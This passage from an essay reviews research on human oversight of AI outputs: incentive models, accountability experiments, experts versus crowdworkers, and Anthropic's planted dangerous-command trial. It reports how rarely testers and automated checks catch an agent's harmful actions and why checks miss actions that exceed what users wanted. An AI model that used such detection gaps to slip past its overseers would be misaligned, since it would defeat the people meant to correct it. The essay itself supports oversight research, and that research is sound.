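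Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate the model in a general form. The AI makes an error with probability *p*. The employer can't observe how hard the overseer works, only whether the final output is right. An overseer who makes no effort passes on whatever the AI produced and is right with probability 1 − *p*. One who checks also catches a share *q* of the errors, which raises the probability of a correct output by *p* × *q*. If the employer pays a bonus for each correct output, and checking costs the overseer an amount *c* in time and effort, then checking is worthwhile for the overseer only if

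*bonus × p × q ≥ c*

The smallest bonus that works is therefore *c* / (*p* × *q*), which grows in proportion to 1/*p*.

Suppose a check takes $1 worth of the overseer's effort and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs the employer $1,000.

| Error rate | Bonus needed per correct output | Expected loss that a check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | $400 |
| 10% | $12.50 | $80 |
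| 1% | $125 | $8 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $0.80 |

At an error rate of 10%, the employer will pay $12.50 to avoid an expected loss of $80. At 1%, a check still prevents $8 of losses for $1 of effort, so the two sides together would gain from it. But the employer would have to pay a $125 bonus on nearly every output, almost always for work the AI got right, so a rational employer gives up on oversight. At 0.1%, checking costs more than it saves.

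More elaborate pay rules don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on the output's accuracy, the expected payment grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This result also applies to bonuses for high average accuracy and random spot checks of ordinary outputs. They propose planting errors and paying people for catching them. In the example, an employer who plants an error in one output in 20 and pays $25 for each catch gives the overseer a $1 incentive to check each output. This costs about $1 per output however reliable the AI is, as long as the overseer can't tell planted errors from real ones.

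The model makes strong assumptions. It leaves out professional pride and concern for others, and its overseers never pay anything back to their employer. If the employer could fine them $125 for each faulty output, overseers would have the same incentive to check at a 1% error rate but would pay only about $0.25 per output on average. Few employees would agree to such fines, but the fear of dismissal has a similar effect. The model also assumes that overseers know the AI's true error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines workers who misjudge what an AI can do and so base their effort on how reliable they believe it is.

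In models of this kind, workers who are almost equally good at verifying AI output may also behave very differently, as Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. In the example above, with a 10% error rate and a $12.50 bonus, someone who catches 81% of errors gains by checking, while someone who catches 79% does better by approving everything.

There is some evidence that people relax when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some of them with recommendations from an AI. According to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with a lower-quality one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) likewise found that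 people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. Neither result shows that money was the reason, since the recruiters may simply have trusted the better AI more.

The model also implies that paying for accuracy encourages checking more when errors are common. If checking catches 80% of errors, a 20-cent bonus makes a check worth 8 cents to a participant in a laboratory study where half the outputs are faulty, but only 0.16 cents with a more reliable AI that makes one error in a hundred outputs. The incentive is 50 times as strong in the laboratory, so a study with many errors could find that payment greatly improves checking even if it would have almost no effect in the workplace.

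### Having to answer to a manager

Employees usually worry more about having to explain a mistake than about bonuses. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) studied this kind of accountability in six experiments. The 1,370 participants imagined they were employees using AI for tasks such as writing advertisements or handling a refund.

Participants in the high-accountability condition read that they had to verify the AI's work thoroughly, submit it to their manager and justify their decisions. Those in the other condition read that they were responsible only for a basic check and that no manager would review the result. Both groups then accepted or rejected the AI's work, which in the first experiment was four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate, one wrongly claimed that the shop was open around the clock, and one promised free shipping on all orders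 when the offer applied only to those above $50. Participants also rated how accountable they felt and how complacent they were about checking.

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable reported more complacency, by 0.14 to 0.32 points for each point lower on the accountability scale. In the first three experiments, more complacent people were also more likely to accept faulty work. Through higher complacency, each one-point drop in accountability raised the log-odds of accepting an error by 0.10 to 0.16, enough to raise an acceptance rate of 50% to between 52% and 54%.

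The total effect of accountability on accepting errors could be close to zero. Apart from its small effect through complacency, accountability had no statistically significant link with accepting errors in these three experiments. For the post about free shipping, the estimate for this remaining link was in the opposite direction and twice as large as the effect through complacency.

The analysis also appears to use how accountable participants felt, not which instructions they received. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever instructions they receive. The instructions also differed in more than accountability. One group read that it should verify everything thoroughly, and the other read that a basic check was enough, so some participants may simply have done as they were told.

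Two of the later experiments suggest when accountability matters. One varied how complicated the task was and how much other urgent work participants were asked to imagine having. Low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was complicated and the workload heavy (a coefficient of 0.37, compared with 0.00 to 0.14 in the other conditions). If this holds for real workloads, laboratory studies that give people one simple task would underestimate how much accountability matters.

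The other experiment varied whether the imaginary employer judged participants on following the procedure or on the outcome. Complacent people were more inclined to go along with the AI's faulty letter when the employer judged procedure, but this link disappeared when it judged the outcome. An overseer whose job is to complete a checklist may feel safe once it is complete, whether or not the AI's work is correct.

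### Money, blame, harm to others and one's own work

Researchers often use "stakes" for four different things, and a laboratory can reproduce some of them much better than others.

Money is the easiest stake to introduce. Researchers can pay for correct answers and make a missed error cost more than a false alarm. They can't reasonably let participants leave poorer than they came, so any penalty has to come out of money the researchers provided. Large bonuses are also possible, as in the Nairobi experiment, which an ethics board approved. But money may be a poor substitute for the stakes of the decision itself. Kaur and colleagues warn that it can become participants' main motive, and someone trying to earn 20 cents may not behave like someone worried about a patient.

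Laboratory studies can expose participants to a mild form of blame. The manager in Le and Kunz's experiments was imaginary, but researchers could have participants explain their approvals to a real expert after the session. This would be uncomfortable enough to matter but would do no lasting damage. Researchers shouldn't put anyone's job or reputation at risk, so a study of a company's own staff has to keep individual results from their managers, which also removes much of what makes blame frightening at work. But overseers can only expect blame for errors that somebody later discovers and traces back to them. Where that seldom happens, a laboratory study without blame is more realistic than it seems.

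Researchers can't ethically expose others to serious harm in an experiment, for example by letting a faulty diagnosis reach a patient to find out whether a doctor would stop it. They could pretend that a patient was waiting, but some laboratories, including the one in Nairobi, forbid such deception. They could instead use a small real loss, such as reducing a donation to charity for each error a participant misses.

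Merely describing a task as important somewhat changes what people say they would do. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked people to assign imaginary projects either to an AI or to a human worker who might enjoy them. Participants gave one percentage point of accuracy the same weight as 3 points of the worker's enjoyment on a 100-point scale when a project was labelled "low stakes", and the same weight as 6 points when it was labelled "high stakes". But they were making a single choice about somebody else's work, and people who agree that accuracy matters may still stop reading carefully when they have many reports to check.

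Damage to one's own work is the most promising of the four, because researchers don't have to invent it. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, developers supervised agents on their own code, so any error they missed would have affected their own work. This is ethical if participants agree to it, keep a backup and face only the errors that their agent would have made anyway. However, researchers then have little control over how many errors occur and may not recognise all of them. A laboratory can create a weaker version by making participants build on what they approve. If an error in the first task adds half an hour to the third, participants have their own reason to look for it.

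## Can students and crowdworkers stand in for professional overseers?

Students and crowdworkers can stand in for professionals when researchers want to know which of two designs works better and the task needs no specialist knowledge. They are a poor guide to how many errors professionals would catch. In two medical experiments, the most experienced doctors gave the correct answer about twice as often as beginners when the AI was wrong, so a study of beginners would underestimate how well the profession catches AI errors. But even the most experienced doctors were wrong in more than half of these cases.

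### Who oversees AI at work

In medicine, the overseer is usually a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that European hospitals must assign qualified staff to each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off. In other fields, teachers check automated grades, caseworkers decide whether to follow a risk score, and developers approve what coding agents do.

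Many overseers have no professional training in the work they supervise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Software workers were the largest occupational group, but people in business, design, management and science also used the tool, often to produce code.

Professional overseers differ from typical participants in more than knowledge. Their habits come from months of using the same system, while a crowdworker's come from completing many short tasks for money. They use the AI because their employer bought it, whereas participants chose to sign up. A caseworker who overrules a risk score may also have to justify the decision to a supervisor, but a participant can reject any output with a click. A laboratory study leaves out this need to justify decisions even if all its participants are professionals.

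### Physicians and a failing AI

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues shows how hard it is to recruit experienced professionals. Of its 48 "physicians", 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, who still work under supervision. Only 11 were experienced physicians.

Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers described the AI as 96% accurate, but they had edited its advice so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice, a procedure known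 as cognitive forcing.

Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block, fewer than the AI did alone. In the two middle blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people did unaided, judging by the first answers of the group that had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they got 58% right. There were only two possible answers, so every correct answer meant rejecting the AI's advice, and 58% is also the rate at which participants detected its errors.

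Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Some seem to have doubted themselves instead. In the group that answered first, participants became less confident in their first answers during the experiment, although those answers did not become less accurate.

Cognitive forcing didn't help. In the last block, participants who had formed their own view first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. This was surprising because *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had reported that such procedures can reduce overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis's review lists cognitive forcing among the few measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately. Most of the experiments in that review used laypeople or crowdworkers, so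 the procedure may work for them but not for physicians. But the tasks also differed, and nobody has run the heart-sound experiment with laypeople.

Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results, but 11 experienced physicians are too few for a good test. The AI's decline was also unusually abrupt, from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases. A real malfunction might be subtler or come and go, which would make it harder to notice. But a hospital doctor might have months of normal performance to compare it with, rather than the ten cases these participants had.

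### Do experts catch more errors?

Professionals know what a correct answer looks like, so they should recognise more errors. But they may trust a familiar tool, or work too fast to look closely. In medical imaging, the evidence mostly suggests that professionals do recognise more errors.

In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists of all experience levels did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

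Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, found a similar gap in a different task. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, first without AI and then with invented AI suggestions, three of which were wrong. On those three photographs, accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among students and from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points in every experience group. So the experienced doctors did better because they already knew more, not because the advice affected them less. Three photographs are a small basis for this conclusion, and other results conflict with it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from several experiments and found that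 misleading advice reduced performance by 17 points among laypeople judging art but by only 7 among dermatologists, though the two groups were doing quite different tasks.

Experts also reject correct advice more often than novices do. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct advice, while novices are more easily misled. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in an experiment that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even when the AI agreed with it. Experts could therefore catch more errors partly because they are generally reluctant to follow AI.

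*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of whether crowdworkers can stand in for professionals, because it gave both groups the same task. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers, recruited and paid through the online platform Prolific, judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Without AI, the two groups were about equally accurate (70% and 71%). With advice from an AI that was right in 80% of cases, tutors rejected 30% of the wrong suggestions on average and crowdworkers 20%, so the tutors appear to be the better overseers.

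But the published averages also imply that tutors rejected 18% of the correct suggestions, compared with 11% for crowdworkers. Both groups had a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, so the tutors were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected more of both. Because the AI was usually right, the crowdworkers had higher overall accuracy. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, so the difference may have little to do with their profession.

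If an AI is mostly right, people who follow it can do well without being able to recognise its errors. This may help explain why research on clinicians' overall performance is mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more.

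### When professional knowledge doesn't help

Professionals can miss errors that require no special knowledge to find. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers told each teacher that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI, chosen at random, and asked what grade the work deserved.

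A teacher who kept the proposed grade would be three points away from the fair one. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair one if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

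The teachers could have found the fair grade by counting, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their mistakes. Some may not have thought that each answer deserved exactly two points. Others may not have looked closely, since the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. The study had no lay participants, so it can't show whether teachers are better or worse than lay people at this task.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the research, emphasises that younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the differences between groups are uncertain. Their analysis also compares reactions to the two labels within each group, so it doesn't show that confident teachers left larger errors than their colleagues did.

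Physicians did little better than laypeople when the disease was invented. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) adapted an experiment they had run earlier with anonymous internet users. They asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians saw the outcome after each decision, but still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They also rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. Like the internet users, they mostly failed to learn that the AI was wrong. Their medical knowledge was no use here, which suggests that experts' advantage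 comes from knowing the subject rather than from a more critical attitude to AI.

### Expertise and coding agents

For coding agents, knowledge of the task seems to matter more than occupation. Anthropic had a model read each session and rate the user's apparent expertise at the task. A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the model found hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for other users. When a session produced code, software workers were only slightly more successful than people in other occupations (34% and 29%).

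These figures suggest that researchers should select participants for their knowledge of the task rather than their job title, and that advanced students could be adequate. But the figures measure success, which doesn't require catching every error, since code with a silent failure can pass its tests and count as a verified success. The expertise rating also depended partly on whether users corrected Claude and what they asked it to verify, so good oversight could itself have raised a user's rating.

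Experts' advantage over intermediate users may be larger for silent failures, since the few advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed noticeably more of them than the intermediate ones did. Experts may also check differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while analysing data with an agent. The experts broke down its plans, steered it and questioned its output, whereas the novices pasted in what it produced and accepted it.

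### Who takes part, and who gets excluded

Researchers often select unusually conscientious participants. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) accepted only Prolific members with at least 1,000 approved submissions and a 99% approval rate, and required them to answer every qualification question correctly. Vinas and colleagues excluded 15 of their original 120 physicians for failing a control question. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but a hospital can't exclude its inattentive doctors so easily. Such screening makes overseers look more attentive than a real workforce, which may partly offset the crowdworkers' lack of knowledge.

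Volunteering has a less predictable effect. Schlicker and colleagues recruited participants through posters, direct contact and word of mouth. People who respond may be more interested in AI than their coworkers, which could make them either more trusting or more critical of it.

Crowdworkers may also have an AI do the study for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. Based on these records and participants' own admissions, they suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdwork platform, had used AI. They could not confirm which participants had used it.

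Attempts to stop crowdworkers from using AI had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, detected use fell from 8% to zero, but among 50 people that drop could be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of the responses were of low quality, such as a "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

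Researchers don't always notice or remove AI-generated answers from crowdworkers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had seen answers they believed were AI-generated, and six of the 44 had kept some of these answers in their data without special treatment.

These estimates come from written answers, whereas many oversight studies only ask people to accept or reject an output. Participants in those studies have less reason to use a chatbot, but there is also less pasted text to reveal it if they do. Participants who ask a capable chatbot whether the output is correct could raise the error detection rate well above what people achieve alone, or lower it if the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the AI under review. The estimates are also more than a year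 old, and browser agents that can complete a whole survey were not widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data.

### When a convenience sample is good enough

A convenience sample is one chosen because it is easy to recruit. It can be adequate for ranking two interfaces, since the same interface may work better for everyone even if professionals catch more errors overall. The experiment with tutors and crowdworkers provides a way to check this. The table shows the share of wrong AI suggestions that each group rejected with each of four displays, calculated from Chen and colleagues' published error rates.

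| What participants saw | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's verdict only | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Verdict and highlighted phrases | 34.6% | 20.8% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 25.0% | 20.3% |
| Verdict, highlights and written reasons | 28.2% | 16.1% |

Both groups rejected fewer wrong suggestions when the AI gave written reasons, and this effect was statistically significant across all participants. Researchers who had tested only crowdworkers would have reached the right conclusion about written reasons, but they might also have concluded that highlighting does harm, which the tutors' results don't support. The difference between the groups on highlighting could be due to chance, since each person saw only four wrong suggestions per display.

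The ranking is less likely to carry over if an interface works only for people with certain knowledge. For example, a display that links each of an AI's claims to a technical source could greatly help a specialist but only slow down a crowdworker who can't follow the source. Researchers who tested it on crowdworkers would then choose the wrong display for specialists. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) called it unclear whether results from crowdworkers would generalise to judges or doctors.

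A convenience sample is inadequate for estimating a profession's readiness. If researchers had tested only inexperienced radiologists on the mammograms, they would have found that 20% of ratings were correct when the advice was wrong, less than half the rate among very experienced radiologists. But when the AI is a consumer product, such as an agent that books holidays, the overseers are ordinary people, and crowdworkers may resemble them more than a technology firm's employees do.

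## What do planted errors and records of real work show?

To learn how overseers behave when they aren't expecting an error, researchers can plant a known error in work that people take to be routine, or they can examine records of decisions people made in their ordinary work. Both kinds of evidence suggest that people catch a much smaller share of errors when errors are rare than they do in studies full of errors. In some workplaces, though, people corrected a faulty system surprisingly well, mostly because they had information that an experiment would probably have left out.

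### One dangerous command in each session

The largest planted-error test of people supervising an AI agent appeared in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

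They blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.6% to 15.8%). They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
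| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the check. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check also blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so a command that got past the check was also more likely to get past a person. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. A person who saw only the few prompts that a check passed on might be more alert than these testers, but the trial didn't test that.

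The decline during sessions is consistent with people tiring of prompts or coming to trust the agent. It could also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who approve everything without reading get through more prompts in the same time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

### What the trial leaves out

Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers, so the 13.6% is hard to interpret. Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers also refused about 3% of harmless prompts, they had some ability to recognise the dangerous command (d′ of roughly 0.8). If they refused 13% of all prompts, they couldn't tell the dangerous command from the rest and blocked it 143 times by chance.

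Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports error rates for an earlier version of the automated check. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a set of changes, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge such a case better because they know what they meant. The testers in the August trial had no project of their own, so they probably had less sense of what they wanted. Automated checks are well suited to catching commands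 that are dangerous in any context, so the trial provides little evidence about errors that depend on the user's intentions.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article explaining why customers should use it. An outside vendor ran the sessions, and the published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct the table, but Anthropic designed the comparison and says only that the commands were clearly dangerous. The software developer Simon Willison commented the next day that constantly asking people to approve actions clearly doesn't work. He also pointed out that the check had let 11% of the commands through, and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

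### The trial and the four defects

The trial handles participants' expectation of failures much better than most laboratory studies do. It uses a single-failure design with over a thousand participants, which makes the estimate unusually precise. The testers knew about the evaluation, so they may still have been more careful than usual.

People can catch far more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which the player approves or refuses an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew their task was to find them. On average they caught 66.3% of the threats. They caught 88.3% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, which is over six times the rate in Anthropic's trial.

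Some of that difference must come from players refusing more commands of every kind. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but they did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands in only 20.8%. They had also chosen to play a game about security, and could play it again once they knew the answers. Wauters warns that threats are rare in everyday work and treats the results mainly as a way to compare kinds of threat.

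The trial is weak on stakes because a dangerous command in a test environment threatens nothing that the tester owns, and someone who noticed it might have approved it for that reason. The vendor recorded only approvals, so the trial can't separate testers who didn't read the prompt from those who read it and didn't care. People working on their own code would probably block more than 13.6%. The automated check applies the same rules whether or not anything is at risk, so the missing stakes lowered only the testers' detection rate. But even if real stakes tripled that rate, it would be 41%, less than half the rate of the check.

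Participants took part in only one session. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that longer use would make oversight worse, at least for people who answer many prompts in a row. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers, but developers in its chart caption. They should have been able to recognise a clearly dangerous command, but people paid to complete a study may approve prompts faster than people who will have to deal with the consequences.

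### Records of real coding sessions

The same article compares real sessions, in which users had something to lose. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

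Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, 60 in each group contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 950 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them would be harmful. If it flagged 2,500 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked attempt looks alarming in the records, only 2.4% would be. Flagging could also have hidden part of a larger advantage for auto mode. Nobody can tell how flagging affected the comparison without the total number of sessions and the number flagged in each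 mode.

Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional. Anthropic recommends manual review when the agent changes important live systems. Users who followed this advice would have put their most dangerous work in the manual group, so serious accidents would be more common there even if manual approval prevented many of them. That explanation works less well for minor harms, where the gap also appeared. The comparison may also be biased against auto mode, because it lets the agent work longer without stopping, which may have created more opportunities for something to go wrong in each session.

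A harmful action in a manually approved session does not always mean that somebody overlooked a prompt, because many users had standing rules that let commands run without one. The comparison is therefore better evidence about manual approval as people use it, including shortcuts such as these rules, than about how well people read prompts, though it is at most suggestive even about the former.

### Why people refuse plans but not prompts

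A high approval rate for permission prompts doesn't by itself show that users click through without reading. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, an overseer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic regards the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate it reported in March was 93%. The rise could mean that users had become less careful, or that the agent was asking for fewer things they didn't want.

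Comparing permission prompts with plans is more informative. Users of the same product rejected 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. Users see a plan before the work starts and can judge it against what they wanted. A permission prompt interrupts them mid-task with a line of code whose effects they may have to work out.

Users may reject a plan without having caught an error, because they changed their mind or preferred another sound approach. So 39% isn't a detection rate and can't be compared directly with 13.6%. It does suggest that the trial tested people at the point where they are least critical. Someone who approves every command may already have prevented a bad one by rejecting the plan that would have led to it.

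### Child-welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

A software fault at one public agency produced something like a planted-error study. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave staff a tool that estimated each child's risk from administrative records and showed a score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, the tool marked an investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

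The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong data, because database queries had returned zeros instead of information about a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those that staff had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff paid attention to the tool. Among cases that should have had the mandatory mark according to the recalculated scores, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they didn't rely on the displayed score alone. When it was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with around 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. The results of the investigations supported these decisions, as more than half of the families with underestimated scores were then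 accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked only because of the fault. Elsewhere on the scale, they treated overestimated scores much like correct ones. One possible reason is that an unnecessary investigation seems less bad than leaving a child in danger. Another is that anyone who opens the records can easily spot a missing family history.

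De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to staff being able to listen to the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was not, and to their having learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. An experiment that showed participants only a short case summary and a score would have removed the first advantage, and one that used crowdworkers would have removed both.

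However, staff could have corrected wrong scores without noticing that they were wrong, because anyone who formed their own view of each case would have investigated more of the underestimated ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind its scores. Whether the caseworker knew about the fault makes no difference to the child, but it matters a lot to a county that relies on its staff to report a broken system.

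The study also had no laboratory condition, so it can't show that the same staff would have done worse in an experiment. The researchers say only that people may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse. The work also differs from approving an agent's commands. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, so going against a score was an ordinary part of the job, whereas refusing a permission prompt is an exception.

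### Radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

Mammography researchers have compared how professionals judge the same cases in the laboratory and at work, a comparison that most research on AI oversight lacks. Their results are mixed.

Evans and colleagues hid test cases in the normal workload of a breast-screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six radiologists in the laboratory session found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so these were detectable. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case during ordinary work.

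The laboratory session also produced more false alarms, 27% compared with 20%, although this could be chance. A greater readiness to report cancer explains only part of the better result. By a rough calculation from these rates, d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the readiness to report had differed, the radiologists would have found about 83% of the cancers at work instead of the 70% they did find. Perhaps they looked more closely when they knew it was a study, or had fewer interruptions. With only 50 cancers, though, it is very uncertain how much of the improvement came from readiness to report and how much from better detection.

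An earlier comparison, *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), found the opposite. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in the laboratory that they had once judged in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Their clinical decisions were significantly better than their laboratory decisions, and they also differed less from one another in the clinic.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest a reason for such results. In two earlier studies that favoured the clinic, radiologists there had computer assistance or extra images that the laboratory didn't provide. Soh and colleagues therefore gave ten expert readers in Australia the same information in both settings. Each judged about 200 examinations they had already reported at work.

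When readers could see earlier images of the same patient, their decisions in the test agreed fairly well with their original ones, scoring 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Another group of readers judged the same images twice under identical laboratory conditions and scored 0.77, so moving from the clinic to the laboratory changed decisions only slightly more than asking the same person again. Without the earlier images, agreement with the original decisions fell to 0.69.

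The readers also seemed to find somewhat more cancers in the test than at work, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the difference may come from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed for sets in which each reader had originally missed half the cancers, a much worse record than these experts would normally have. On a second reading, the readers would find some of the cancers they had missed simply because people don't make the same mistakes every time.

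The three comparisons are easier to reconcile if laboratories have two opposite effects. They help people by making cancers common and removing other tasks, and they hinder them by withholding information they would have at work. The first effect was evidently stronger in the comparison by Evans and colleagues, while the second may have been stronger in *The "laboratory" effect*.

### A reading aid that failed in practice

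Some laboratory studies test whether a tool helps people rather than how well they do without it. These results can also fail to carry over to real work, as happened with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* is one of the studies that made the software look promising. In it, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later turned out to have cancer. They identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it, and all but two of them improved. The share of healthy women they would have called back for more tests also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

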